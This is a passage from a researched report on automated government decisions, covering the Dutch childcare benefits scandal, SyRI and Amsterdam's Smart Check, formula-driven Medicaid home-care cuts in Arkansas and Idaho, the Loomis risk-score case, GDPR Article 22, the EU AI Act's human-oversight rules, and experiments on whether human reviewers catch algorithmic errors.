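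The legal standard also differed. Article 8 gave the Hague judges grounds to set a statute aside. The benefits judges mainly asked what a statute meant, and once the highest court had answered, a district judge who disagreed could expect to lose on appeal. But they could also have applied the general principles of good governance, which exist to protect people from disproportionate decisions, and the committee blamed them for dismissing those principles. The Council of State's judges regretted that they had not changed their approach to the childcare cases when, from 2015, they scrutinised the government more closely on matters such as gas extraction and motorways.

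SyRI was probably also easier for a court to strike down. The judges held that a state has a special responsibility when it introduces new technology, whereas reclaiming a benefit looks like routine administration. SyRI had been used in only five projects, so ending it disrupted little. The judgment also came after the childcare scandal had become public, which may have made the judges less willing to trust the state's assurances. Two cases are too few to show how much each of these differences mattered.

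The SyRI case weakens one argument against relying on courts, Danaher's fear that people cannot control software they do not understand. The Hague judges stopped SyRI because they could not find out how it worked. They did not need to understand the model to decide that the state had failed to justify it. The case does not show whether they could have judged a complex model that the state had fully disclosed.

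The childcare scandal exposes a gap in the fourth condition for keeping control of automated government, which is that officials obey the courts. Obedience helps only if judges are willing to ask whether a result is fair, and Dutch officials could point to a court that was wrong. The Australian case was different because officials there disregarded a tribunal that was right.

### The inquiry, the resignation and compensation

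The parliamentary committee questioned ministers and senior officials under oath in November 2020 and published its report on 17 December. It blamed the cabinet, parliament, the tax authority and the courts, and said that for years the parents "never had a chance". Ministers had received some warnings, including letters sent by and on behalf of victims to Lodewijk Asscher, then minister of social affairs, in 2013 and 2014. Prime minister Mark Rutte, who had chaired a cabinet committee on fraud, conceded that its emphasis on toughness might have made officials feel they could cross boundaries.

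Rutte's government resigned on 15 January 2021, but his party won the election two months later and he remained prime minister. The highest court took longer to accept its share of the blame. Van Ettekoven (2021), the head of its judicial division, responded that January that it was decidedly unusual for a parliamentary committee to judge the court's legal work. By November he had apologised, saying in a statement, "We should have offered these parents better legal protection" (Dutch News, *Highest Dutch court apologises to childcare benefit scandal victims*, 2021).

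Compensation has been much slower than the harm. Each recognised victim receives at least €30,000, according to Rijksoverheid's *Alle gedupeerde ouders hebben de integrale beoordeling doorlopen* (2026), and the average is more than €40,000. At that average, the total for 43,000 people is at least €1.7 billion. By February 2026 officials had assessed every case individually, but about 7,400 parents were contesting the result. By March about 19,000 had asked for more money, for example because they had lost a home or a job, and 3,300 had received it. About 9,000 were waiting for a commission that would have needed another 15 years to reach them all, so the government asked them to choose a faster procedure.

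Palmen, who wrote the warning in 2017, is now the state secretary responsible for compensation. In September 2026 she told parliament that the government might miss its target of making every eligible parent an offer by the end of 2027. One foundation handles about 300 claims a month and needs to handle at least 675, according to Hart van Nederland's *Toeslagenherstel dreigt weer te vertragen, staatssecretaris grijpt opnieuw in* (2026). At its current pace, it would finish around mid-2029. Enneking reports in *Kabinet wil regels hersteloperatie toeslagenaffaire verduidelijken* (2026) that in October the cabinet sent parliament a bill that clarifies the steps and deadlines of the process.

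These delays show a risk of large-scale automation. An agency can quickly create tens of thousands of debts by applying uniform rules, but somebody has to examine each family's case to find out how the debts harmed it. Australia could refund most Robodebt victims by reversing a calculation, but no calculation can establish what a Dutch family lost when it had to sell its house.

The children have begun to win their own cases. The Hague District Court held the state liable to three children whose mother had received €197,092, according to De Dagelijkse Standaard's *Kinderen van toeslagenmoeder die €197.092 kreeg, winnen nu zelf van de Staat*. As in the SyRI case, the judges relied on a treaty, this time on children's rights. They called the family exceptional, so other children will not automatically succeed.

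### Amsterdam's attempt to build a fair model

Amsterdam's welfare department believed it could detect fraud with software and still respect people's rights. It developed Smart Check, a model that helped staff decide which welfare applications to investigate. MIT Technology Review investigated the project with the newsroom Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Trouw, and published *Inside Amsterdam’s high-stakes experiment to create fair welfare AI* (Guo and Geiger, 2025) in June 2025.

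The city took unusual care with Smart Check. It brought in academics and consultants, and when early tests showed ethnic bias, it adjusted the model to remove that bias, according to Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI*. It then piloted the model on real applications. Some biases remained, including one against women, the Rainforest Journalism Fund reports. City officials concluded that Smart Check was neither fair nor effective enough and abandoned it in 2023.

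A correction that works in tests can fail in use because engineers adjust the model with data on past applicants, and new applicants may differ from them. Equalising mistakes between ethnic groups also does not guarantee that men and women will be treated equally. The city found the problem because it measured the results on live cases before it depended on the system.

Amsterdam is the best Dutch evidence that responsible officials can control a machine themselves, because they abandoned the model without a judge having to intervene. This was fairly easy because staff could go on selecting applications without it. But the city set its own standard of fairness, and a less scrupulous city could have declared similar results acceptable. Abandoning the model also did not make the caseworkers' choices fair, since caseworkers may have biases that nobody has measured as carefully.

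### Dutch rules on government algorithms

European data protection law requires an agency to assess the risks before it processes personal data in a way that could seriously threaten people's rights. In the SyRI case, the state said it had done this when it drafted the SyRI law and did not need to do it again for each project. The judges did not accept this without further explanation, which gives agencies a reason to assess each use separately.

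The government also launched a public Algorithm Register in December 2022, at first without a legal duty to use it. The register's *Researchworthiness* entry for Smart Check, last updated in September 2025, gives the model's purpose, lists three assessments of its effects and marks it as out of use. After journalists filed a public records request, Amsterdam also disclosed several versions of the model and data on how it had evaluated applicants, according to the Pulitzer Center. The state had refused to reveal SyRI's model for fear that fraudsters would adapt, but Amsterdam risked less because it no longer used its model.

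A second parliamentary inquiry, which reported in 2024, recommended a budget of €100 million for the data protection authority, wider access to legal aid and more human contact between officials and citizens, according to Dutch News' *Childcare benefit report slams failings which ruined lives* (2024). Legal aid would help applicants where the register cannot. The register's entry for Smart Check gives a general email address for the city's algorithm staff, which is useful to a researcher, but an applicant under investigation would need a letter telling her that a model had selected her, and the name of an official who could reconsider her case.

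## Home-care cuts in Arkansas and Idaho

Courts in the US states of Arkansas and Idaho stepped in while disabled people were still suffering from cuts that a formula had made to their care. One group in Arkansas got an order within two weeks of suing, whereas most victims of Robodebt and the Dutch childcare scandal waited years for a court to help them.

Both states run home-care programs under Medicaid, the public health insurance that the federal government and the states jointly fund for people on low incomes. The programs pay for help with tasks such as getting out of bed, washing and eating, so that people do not have to live in an institution.

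### How the formulas set a person's care

For about 17 years, Arkansas let nurses decide how many hours of help each person needed, commonly up to 56 a week, according to a case summary by the legal research service Midpage. In January 2016 the state began setting the hours with a formula called Resource Utilization Groups, according to the Arkansas Department of Human Services' *Court ordered information*. Officials said the old system had invited favouritism and the new one was "much more objective", while recipients pointed to a lack of evidence of such bias, according to University of Michigan IHPI's *What happens when an algorithm cuts your health care*.

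The Guardian's *What happened when a ‘wildly irrational’ algorithm made crucial healthcare decisions* (2021) reports that nurses still visited people at home and asked 286 questions. The formula used about 60 of the answers to sort each person into a tier, and each tier came with a standard number of hours of care. Nurses who thought the result was too low could not change it.

Tiers make small differences in score matter a great deal. In a simplified example, people who score 10 or more get 40 hours of care a week and everyone else gets 25. Someone whose score drops from 10 to 9 loses 15 hours, while someone whose score drops from 20 to 10 loses none. In Arkansas, a single point for something like a recent fever or an open pressure sore could greatly change a person's hours for the year. Assessors also made mistakes. One recorded that a double amputee had no mobility problem, because he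 could get around in a wheelchair.

Idaho's formula set a yearly budget in dollars for about 3,600 adults with developmental disabilities. The federal judge B. Lynn Winmill, in *K.W. ex rel. D.W. v. Armstrong*, his 2016 ruling on the system, describes the calculation. An assessor recorded, for example, whether a person used the toilet independently or needed supervision, assistance or total support. The software started from a fixed sum and added or subtracted an amount for each answer. One woman's calculation began like this:

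$24,476.75 (starting sum) − $3,190.68 (her age) + $8,881.87 (her living situation) = $30,167.94

Further answers raised or lowered the total, and she had to plan a year's care within the resulting budget. An assessor still judged what she could do, but the software calculated her budget from that judgment. Part of the assessment involved copying scores from 17 pages of a booklet and adding them by hand, and a few points could change a budget by thousands of dollars.

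### How much care people lost

The people who sued Arkansas alleged that the formula had cut their hours by 43% on average, according to Justia's *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood*. People who sue have probably lost more than most. Their lawyer, Kevin De Liban, estimates in *Medicaid Home-Based Care* that about 4,000 of the program's 8,000 recipients faced cuts of 20% to 50%. The state said that many others had gained hours, but recipients complained that it could not produce figures for either group.

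Tammy Dobbs, who has cerebral palsy and cannot use her hands, went from eight hours of help a day to about four. She had to train herself to use the toilet at set times. Others went without food, lay in soiled clothing or missed treatment.

The plaintiffs in Idaho alleged cuts of up to 42% in a complaint quoted by Courthouse News Service. The Guardian reports that one man, Larkin Seiler, lost half his budget.

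Brant Fries, the University of Michigan professor who designed the Arkansas formula, told The Guardian that it divided whatever the state was willing to spend, rather than calculating how much care people needed. He did not claim that this amount was right. Some of the suffering therefore came from the state's decision about how many hours to give each tier, and would have happened even if the program had no errors.

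### Errors that came out in court

De Liban worked for Legal Aid of Arkansas, which represents poor people free of charge. In 2016 he sued in federal court on behalf of Bradley Ledgerwood, who has cerebral palsy, and an elderly woman named Ethel Jacobs. At the hearing he asked Fries to work out Jacobs's category from her assessment. Fries found that the state's software had wrongly put her in a less severe category, according to Legal Aid of Arkansas's *Federal judge orders DHS to stop benefit cuts* (2016). The state's lawyers admitted the mistake and promised to restore her hours.

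The Markup (2020) reports that the company that supplied the software had failed to account properly for diabetes and cerebral palsy, which lowered the care hours of hundreds of people. The company's president accepted that it had handled cerebral palsy wrongly, but he defended the version without diabetes, which New York also used. Fries did not call leaving out diabetes an error either, but he told the state that it had hurt about 19% of recipients.

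Ordinary appeals had not exposed any of this. De Liban says that at one point before the ruling, 196 people had appealed and nine had won, most of them Legal Aid clients who argued about procedure. Some of the other 187 may have lost hours of care because of faulty code without knowing it.

The creator of the Arkansas system could explain it, and the error in Jacobs's case came to light because he did. The nurses who used the formula and the people whose care it set did not understand it. This is a milder problem than the one Danaher fears, since a court can solve it by calling the right witness. In a 2026 commentary, Ramos and Stojmenova Duh write that nobody, including its creators, could fully explain the system, and that a federal court therefore called it "wildly irrational", but the phrase comes from De Liban, who told The Guardian that the algorithm was "to our eyes, pretty wildly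 irrational".

### Arkansas brings the formula back

The federal court ruled in November 2016 that the state had to tell people why it was reducing their hours. The state rewrote its notices and kept using the formula.

Legal Aid then tried a different argument in state court. Arkansas agencies must give the public notice of a proposed rule before they adopt it. The department had announced that it was merging two care programs, but had not properly disclosed the new way of setting hours. Seven recipients sued on 26 January 2017, and 12 days later the court temporarily barred the department from using the formula to cut their hours. The state's Supreme Court upheld the order in November, accepting that money could not make up for the harm and that the seven did not have to go through the department's own appeals first.

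The order protected only those seven. Everyone else waited until 14 May 2018, when Judge Wendell Griffen ruled that the notice had been inadequate and barred the department from using the formula on anyone until it had adopted the rule properly. The department could lawfully bring the formula back after giving proper notice, because he had not ruled that it was inaccurate or unfair.

Within days the department proposed an emergency rule to keep the formula, and a committee of legislators approved it that same week, according to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *DHS to appeal ban on formula; algorithm pared home-based care* (2018). The Associated Press (2018) reported that Griffen suspended the rule and held the department in contempt of court. The state's Supreme Court later overturned the contempt finding. Chief Justice Dan Kemp dissented, writing that the department appeared to have "circumvented"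 Griffen's order by "running to the legislature", the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette reported.

Arkansas switched to another system in 2019. De Liban describes the new system as less complex but still based on algorithms, and says it found 30% of the people on the program ineligible for any care. Many lost their care before they could appeal, although Legal Aid had warned the state more than 20 times that this was illegal. Jacquelyn Dearmore, 71, appealed and asked to keep her hours of care during the appeal. She said in a lawsuit that the state cut them from 33 to 24 a week anyway, according to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *2nd suit filed over in-home care cuts*. In 2023 the state agreed to pay $120,000 each to Dearmore and two others, plus $100,000 for Legal Aid's fees and costs, according to Legal Aid of Arkansas' *Arkansas DHS agrees to pay $460,000 to settle case* (2023).

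### The due process ruling in Idaho

When Idaho's Department of Health and Welfare cut budgets in 2011, it refused to disclose its formula and called the reasons for the cuts "trade secrets", according to the ACLU of Idaho's *K.W. v. Armstrong*. The ACLU, a civil liberties group, sued in January 2012. The court restored the plaintiffs' old budgets and barred new cuts until the department explained them and handed over the documents behind its calculations. The court later extended this protection to everyone in the program.

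The documents showed how badly the department had built the formula. The department began with 3,512 records and discarded about 1,300 that were plainly wrong. Many of the rest had ID numbers that matched nobody or lacked essential data. In the end the software used 733 records, about 21% of the original. The department argued that this was a statistically adequate sample. Winmill answered that so many known errors suggested there were unknown ones too, and that quality control was poor.

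Officials estimated that the formula gave too little to between 10% and 15% of participants, or roughly 360 to 540 people, but they had never checked the actual number. A manager testified that the department had intended to test the formula regularly but had stopped on legal advice during the lawsuit that exposed the problem. This delayed repairs to the formula.

The department abolished a process that had let staff reconsider the software's figures, even though they had raised 62% of the budgets they reviewed. The share of all budgets that were too low would be much smaller than 62% if people mostly asked for a review when their budget looked too low, but the reviewers were still finding problems.

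In the appeals that remained, a manager could raise a budget only if the person's "health and safety" required it. Nobody had defined the phrase, and people whose appeals failed at this stage did not learn why. Nearly 39% of participants had no legal guardian, and the department paid nobody specifically to help them appeal. Participants could look at their answers in the scoring booklet but could not copy them or use the booklet at a hearing, because its publisher held the copyright.

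In March 2016 Winmill ruled that the system violated due process, the constitutional right to notice, reasons and a fair hearing before the state takes something away. He also held that the formula was so unreliable that it arbitrarily deprived people of their benefits. He gave the department 90 days to submit plans for giving participants access to the booklet, finding each of them a competent helper before confirming a cut, defining "health and safety", and improving and regularly testing the formula.

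Idaho therefore could not reissue the same formula with a clearer letter, as Arkansas had done after its federal case. The ruling also avoided the weakness Citron saw in individual hearings, where the cost of investigating a program always looks too high for one claimant. Winmill awarded the plaintiffs' lawyers $400,234 for their work to that point. No court would spend that much on one person's budget, but it comes to about $111 per participant.

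### Ten years without a replacement

The two sides settled, and the court approved the agreement in January 2017. Idaho promised a new formula and let people keep their older budgets in the meantime if those were higher. It missed a June 2022 deadline set by the court.

Idaho had chosen an assessment whose publisher refused to share the manual with the people being assessed. In 2023, according to the ACLU of Idaho's *Medicaid holds online update on assessment tool* (2025), the court ruled that setting budgets while hiding the manual "defies logic and is antithetical to principles of due process". The publisher then stopped working with Idaho, which had to start again. Insisting on disclosure protected people from another secret formula, but it caused years of delay.

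In March 2025 the U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho held the department in civil contempt. Its *Memorandum Decision & Order* (2025) acknowledges the department's "serious and significant efforts" and treats the department's claim of substantial compliance as a close call. But the department had decided to delay without asking for more time. By November 2025 the state still had no new system in place.

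### What the courts restored

The courts did more for notice and reasons than for the rest of the five conditions. Arkansas began listing which answers had changed since a person's last assessment. Idaho agreed to let the public inspect and copy its methods for setting budgets. The cuts under Arkansas's replacement system show that a state can give better notice and still deny people a timely hearing.

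The courts only partly restored the third condition, an official with power to change the result. Idaho's managers had to follow a written standard, but its hearing officers could not change a budget themselves. Arkansas's nurses did not get their discretion back. The federal Medicaid agency told the state it would not approve "a subjective methodology such as professional discretion", according to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *DHS told to apply disabled care tool*.

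Arkansas still had nurses who visited people and could have set their hours of care without the software, but the agency that shared the cost would not allow it. A government can become dependent on software because of a funding condition, even while its staff still know how to do the work. Idaho could fall back on old budgets, but a budget from before 2011 is a poor guide to what someone needs in 2025.

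Judges seem better able to stop a bad system than to make an agency produce a good one. Idaho complied far better with orders not to cut budgets than with the order to build a new formula. Arkansas looked for a way around its order within days.

All of this depended on lawyers who did not charge the recipients. Federal law lets courts order a losing state to pay the other side's legal fees in such cases, which helps, but a lawyer must first take the case and work on it for years. A victory in one state also does not stop other states from adopting similar tools. Legal aid lawyers and other nonprofits have since backed a lawsuit against Nebraska's assessment system, according to the National Health Law Program's *Nebraskan with Disabilities, Backed by Four Nonprofits, Sues State*.

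A legislature can also reduce care without changing the formula. In 2026 Idaho cut payments to companies that provide daily support to disabled people by $21.8 million for the coming fiscal year, according to Spokane Public Radio's *Idaho lawmakers dodged Medicaid expansion repeal* (2026). Some lawmakers said they had approved earlier pay rises partly to accompany the new budget tool, which had not arrived. The 2016 ruling could not prevent the cut, because Winmill had required Idaho to divide its money fairly but had declined to rule that it must ignore its budget.

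## Laws that require a human to decide

The nurses in Arkansas visited the people whose care a formula was cutting, but they had no power to change its results. Lawmakers and judges in several countries have tried to prevent such cases by requiring a human to make the decision, or at least to be able to change it. Their rules differ in how much the human has to do: an official can meet some of them by clicking a button. The EU's highest court has only recently begun to explain when that is not enough.

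### A secret risk score in Wisconsin

Prosecutors in Wisconsin accused Eric Loomis of driving the car in a drive-by shooting. He said he had driven it only afterwards, and he pleaded guilty to two lesser charges. The judge who sentenced him to six years in prison cited a report from COMPAS, commercial software that compares a person with similar people to predict whether he will reoffend, according to ABA Journal's *Judges can consider predictive data on risk of reoffending in limited circumstances*. The report rated Loomis a high risk. He could check the facts in it, but the software's owner kept the scoring method secret. Loomis argued that this secrecy denied him due process, and also objected that the software took his gender into account.

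The Wisconsin Supreme Court's *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016) upheld Loomis's sentence because the judge had also relied on independent factors. Under the ruling, a judge may consider a COMPAS score but may not let it determine whether someone goes to prison or for how long, and must explain what else supports the sentence. Each report must also warn the judge of the software's limits, including that its method is secret and that some studies suggest it rates too many minority offenders as high-risk. ProPublica's *State High Court Rules On Crime Predictor* (2016) notes that the court cited the news organisation's investigation of COMPAS. The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2017.

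It is hard to tell whether a judge has followed this rule. Suppose a judge would have given a man four years on the facts alone, but sees a high score and gives him six. She can justify six years by his criminal record and the seriousness of the offence, and her written reasons may show no sign that the score affected the sentence. Justice Shirley Abrahamson of the Wisconsin Supreme Court agreed with the result but wrote separately that judges who use such tools must put "a meaningful process of reasoning" on the record. That would help an appeal court, but the judge herself may not know how much the score influenced her.

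A Harvard Law Review comment, *State v. Loomis* (2017), argues that the warnings are unlikely to make judges sceptical of risk scores, partly because judges are poorly equipped to evaluate the software. It also notes that judges find it a heavy responsibility to predict who will reoffend, and that the scores seem to relieve some of this anxiety.

Four months before Loomis lost, a federal judge ruled that Idaho had violated due process by setting each person's budget with a formula whose scoring booklet people could not use at their own hearings. COMPAS, by contrast, was one influence on a judge who could ignore it. The Wisconsin court in effect let the judge's involvement make up for the software's secrecy, which gives the defendant little protection if the judge follows the score.

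### Article 22 and the token signature

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in 2018, covers companies and most public agencies. Its Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the Court of Justice of the European Union treated this as a general prohibition, which applies even if the person never invokes it.

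Under Article 22's three exceptions, an organisation may fully automate a decision if doing so is necessary for a contract with the person, if the person has explicitly consented, or if EU or national law authorises it. Governments will mostly use the last exception. A parliament could let a tax office's software settle claims alone, as long as the statute contains safeguards. According to the Court, the safeguards must at least let people obtain human intervention, give their point of view and challenge the result. Article 22 therefore does not always ensure that a human decides, because in an authorised system people may reach a human only after the software has decided against them.

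Article 22 covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing, which gives agencies another way to avoid it. If a clerk clicks "confirm" on 200 of the software's refusals a day, the agency can argue that a human made all 200 decisions and that Article 22 does not apply. *CJEU's first ruling on Article 22 GDPR*, an analysis by the London barristers' chambers Cloisters, says this had "long been a concern" before the Court first ruled on the provision. European data protection authorities had rejected the argument in guidance from 2018, which requires human involvement to be more than a token gesture and to come from someone with the authority and competence to change the decision. But guidance does not bind the courts, and an outsider can rarely find out how long a clerk looked at a file.

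### When a score counts as the decision

The Court's first ruling on Article 22 came in December 2023 and concerned SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA calculates the probability that a person will repay a loan and sends this score to banks. A bank refused a loan to a woman, identified as OQ in the judgment, after receiving unfavourable information from SCHUFA. When she asked SCHUFA what information it held on her, it told her the score and roughly how it calculates scores, but called the factors and their weights a trade secret. It added that it only supplied information and that the banks made the decisions.

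If this had been right, OQ could not have got an explanation from anyone, because SCHUFA would not have had to explain a decision it had not made, and the bank did not know how the score was calculated.

The Court held that the score was itself an automated decision, because a low score led the bank to refuse the loan "in almost all cases". It read "decision" broadly enough to include the result of a calculation. If a score counted only as preparation for the bank's decision, companies could avoid Article 22 by splitting the work between them. SCHUFA's scoring is therefore unlawful unless one of the three exceptions covers it, and the German court that had referred the case seriously doubted that German law provided one.

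The ruling makes a token signature much less useful. A court can now look at how often the people who receive a score depart from it, rather than having to work out what a clerk was thinking. Clerks questioned fewer than 1% of the recommendations made by Poland's program for profiling unemployed people, which the country abolished in 2019. Someone facing a similar program today could argue that the program makes the decisions. Showing that the recommendations were good would not help the agency, because Article 22 covers accurate automated decisions as well as wrong ones.

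The ruling's reach is less clear. As Verfassungsblog (2023), a blog on constitutional law, points out, the score counted as a decision because of a factual finding about how banks use it. The Court did not say whether the score would still count if a bank followed it in 70% of cases. Its argument about closing a gap also fits cases involving two organisations better than cases where a single agency calculates the score and its own clerk signs the letter, because that agency could explain the score.

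Software that only selects people for investigation is another uncertain case. The Dutch childcare model only picked out applications for officials to check by hand. But under the "all or nothing" rule, a family could lose its whole allowance if the check found a small error. A court could reasonably regard that selection as significant, although SCHUFA does not settle the matter. Dutch judges had left a similar question open when they struck down SyRI.

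### What an explanation has to contain

In a second case, an Austrian mobile operator refused a customer a phone contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria rated the customer's credit as too poor. An Austrian court found that Dun & Bradstreet had not given the "meaningful information about the logic involved" that the GDPR requires, and another court then asked what the company had to provide.

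In February 2025, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that the company has to describe the procedure it actually applied, so that the customer can understand which personal data it used and how, according to the court's press release on the judgment, *Automated credit assessment* (2025). The company might tell the customer how much a change in the data would have altered the result. For example, it could say that the operator would have accepted someone with €200 more income a month. Handing over the algorithm is not enough, because a customer cannot be expected to work out the reasons from a formula.

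A company can still claim that the explanation would reveal a trade secret, but it must then show the information to a court or data protection authority, which weighs the company's interest in secrecy against the customer's right to know. National law may not automatically deny access when a trade secret is at stake. Loomis had no such right to an explanation, and in the SyRI case the Dutch state did not even let the judges see how its model worked.

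An explanation of this kind would probably have exposed Robodebt's central mistake. The woman in the earlier example could have seen that the department had spread her wages over 26 fortnights, and that she would have owed nothing if it had counted them only in the 13 she worked.

But the GDPR grants this right for automated decisions that Article 22 covers. If an official seriously considers a score along with other evidence, the decision may fall outside Article 22, and the agency may not have to explain the score. As in Wisconsin, a person can get less information about the software because a human took part.

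### Oversight under the EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, partly closes this gap. Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation of decisions that seriously affect them and rely on the output of certain "high-risk" systems, even when a human makes the decision. These systems include those that assess whether people qualify for public benefits, and many that police forces, border agencies and courts use. According to the European Commission's *Article 86*, the agency has to explain the main elements of the decision and the AI's part in it.

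The Act also sets out what a human overseer must be able to do. The current wording, in the European Commission's *Article 14*, requires companies to build high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, overseers must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions
- remain aware of automation bias
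- interpret the output correctly
- decide in any particular case not to use the system, or to disregard or reverse its output
- halt the system with a "stop" button or something similar.

The rule is stricter for systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical features. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. However, where this requirement would be disproportionate, EU or national law can waive it for police, border and asylum authorities, whose mistakes can lead to an arrest or a deportation.

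The European Commission's *Article 26* also requires an agency that uses a high-risk system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. The agency must tell people that it is using the system on them and keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months. Six months is short for a benefits dispute. The Dutch tax authority sometimes checked childcare claims five years after paying them, so an agency that kept logs for only six months could have deleted them long before a case reached a judge.

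These provisions come closer than Article 22 to meeting the third condition for keeping control, that a named official has the power to change the result. But they do not require the official to look at each case, and they set no minimum time for doing so. An overseer who has full authority but must handle 200 files a day may still approve everything. *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, by Laux and Ruschemeier, examines how the Act unevenly divides responsibility for reducing automation bias between the companies that supply a system and the organisations that use it. Suppliers must enable overseers to stay aware of the bias, but a person can know about a bias and still have it. Experiments on human reviewers are needed to test whether awareness reduces it.

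The stop button also only partly meets the fifth condition, the ability to work without the machine. An overseer can halt a system that calculates pensions, but pensioners will go unpaid unless the agency still employs people who can do the calculations.

The Act would probably not have covered Robodebt, because it excludes software that only follows rules written entirely by people, such as dividing a year's income by 26. Article 22, by contrast, applies to automated processing of any kind.

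### The new dates

Article 14 does not yet apply to these systems. The EU had planned to apply its rules on high-risk AI from 2 August 2026, but shortly before that date *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses that the Act lists, such as assessing benefit claims, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The regulation's stated reasons are that technical standards were late and that member states had been slow to set up enforcement authorities.

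Systems already on the market when the rules start to apply are covered only if their design later changes significantly. But systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed. A welfare ministry that installs one in November 2027 could therefore use it for more than two and a half years before Article 14 applies.

The Omnibus postponed the provisions that define which systems are high-risk, but not the chapter that contains the right to an explanation. It is therefore unclear whether anyone can rely on that right before December 2027.

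### Looser rules in Britain and a proposal in Brussels

Britain kept the GDPR after leaving the EU but has since replaced Article 22. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 loosens the rules on fully automated decisions, as the lawyer Emma Erskine-Fox explains in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*. Since 5 February 2026, organisations have generally been free to make such decisions if they provide safeguards. Previously, they could do so only under a few narrow exceptions. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the data protection regulator, describes the change as a move from a prohibition to "a right of challenge with safeguards", according to Inside Privacy's *UK ICO Consults on Draft Automated Decision-Making Guidance*.

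This puts more of the burden on the people affected. If a council's software wrongly refuses a housing grant, the council must tell the applicant about the decision and let her contest it before a human. But she has to notice the mistake and complain, which many victims of Robodebt did not manage to do. Stricter limits remain for sensitive information such as health data, so a British council would have less freedom to automate home-care decisions like those in Arkansas.

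British law now deals directly with token signatures by treating a decision as fully automated if there was no "meaningful human involvement" in it. Under the *Data Protection Act 2018*, which contains the version for police and other law enforcement bodies, anyone judging this must consider how far the decision was reached by profiling, meaning the automated evaluation of a person. The police can withhold the usual safeguards, for example to protect an investigation, but a human must then reconsider the decision as soon as practicable.

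The same Act lets a minister make regulations that define which kinds of human involvement count as meaningful. A minister could use this power to decide whether the clerk who confirms 200 refusals a day is meaningfully involved. Parliament has to approve the regulations, so the choice would at least be public.

The ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026) is still draft guidance, published for consultation on 31 March. In *AI and recruitment*, the law firm Edwin Coe expected a final version later in the year, followed by a statutory code of practice. In a draft impact assessment that May, the ICO (2026) reported evidence that organisations apply the idea of meaningful human involvement inconsistently.

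The EU may loosen Article 22 as well. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewording it as a list of cases in which automated decisions are allowed. The proposal would also clarify that an organisation can rely on the exception for contracts even if a human could have taken the decision. This second change would matter more to banks and insurers than to governments, which usually rely on legislation rather than contracts. The AI Omnibus of 2026 left Article 22 unchanged.

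### Rules in the United States and India

The United States has no federal counterpart to Article 22. In April 2025 the White House budget office told federal agencies to ensure human oversight of "high-impact" AI, and to offer the people affected a timely human review and a chance to appeal where appropriate. An agency's chief AI officer can waive these requirements for a particular use by giving written reasons. A later administration could withdraw the instruction without asking Congress.

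California's privacy regulator defined human involvement more exactly in rules it adopted in 2025. A person counts as involved only if she knows how to interpret the software's output, analyses it along with other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. A clerk who clicks "confirm" without opening the file would not count. The rules apply to companies, which have until January 2027 to comply with this part, but not to the state's own agencies.

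The High Court of Kerala, in southern India, took a simpler approach in July 2025 and forbade the state's lower courts to use AI to reach findings or decide cases. They may use approved tools for work such as translation, but someone has to check the results, and each court must record every use. A judge there presumably could not consult a score like the one in Loomis's report, so nobody would have to work out how far it influenced the sentence. The High Court still depends on judges to record the tools they use.

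## Experiments on whether human reviewers catch machine errors

Laws that require an official to review a machine's decisions protect people only if the official notices when the machine is wrong. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2021) compared this assumption with research on how people use algorithms. He collected 41 laws, guidelines and other documents that call for human oversight of government software. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, 14 stress that officials keep their discretion, and seven demand "meaningful" human input. The documents rarely cite evidence that the oversight works. Green concluded that most research suggests people cannot reliably do what these policies require.

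Reviewers can trust a machine too much or too little. Automation bias, or undue trust in a machine's output, leads people to miss problems the machine did not flag (errors of omission) and to act on its wrong recommendations (errors of commission). Algorithm aversion is the tendency to ignore a tool after seeing it make mistakes, even if it is still more accurate than the person using it.

Green found examples of both kinds of failure. Police in London who oversaw a live facial recognition system believed its matches were right three times as often as they were. Judges in several parts of the United States often rejected a program's advice to release defendants before trial, and were often harsher towards Black defendants than towards white defendants with the same risk score.

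The studies differ greatly in who the reviewers were and what they could see, which helps explain why some reviewers did much better than others.

### Volunteers with a risk score

Green and Chen (2019), in *Disparate Interactions*, recruited 554 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Each participant read short profiles of 25 real defendants and estimated how likely each one was to miss court or be arrested again if released before trial. A randomly chosen group also saw predictions from a model that Green and Chen had built. All the defendants had been released, so Green and Chen knew whether each one had missed court or been arrested again.

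They scored every estimate with the formula 1 − (estimate − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 if the defendant broke the terms of release and 0 if he complied. For example, someone who puts the risk at 30% scores 1 − 0.3² = 0.91 if the defendant complies and 1 − 0.7² = 0.51 if he doesn't. A false positive here is a defendant who complied but whose estimated risk was above 50%.

| | Average score | False positives |
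|---|---|---|
| People without the model's prediction | 0.756 | 17.7% |
| People who saw the prediction | 0.786 | 14.8% |
| The model alone | 0.807 | 10.1% |

The prediction helped people, but most of them would have done better to copy it. Only 23.7% of those who saw it beat the model, while 64.1% did worse. More confident participants tended to be less accurate. Participants could generally tell how much the model had influenced them, but they could not judge how accurate the model was or when to resist it. This casts doubt on the EU AI Act's premise that overseers will do better if they remain aware of automation bias.

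Participants also used the model differently depending on the defendant's race. When it predicted a higher risk than participants had estimated without it, it influenced estimates about Black defendants 25.9% more strongly than estimates about white defendants. When it predicted a lower risk, race made no difference. The model did not use race, so this bias came from how participants responded to it.

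In *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, Green and Chen ran a second experiment that added decisions about loans and tried several ways of presenting the model's predictions. Almost every version made people more accurate, but none led them to rely on the model more when it performed well and less when it performed badly.

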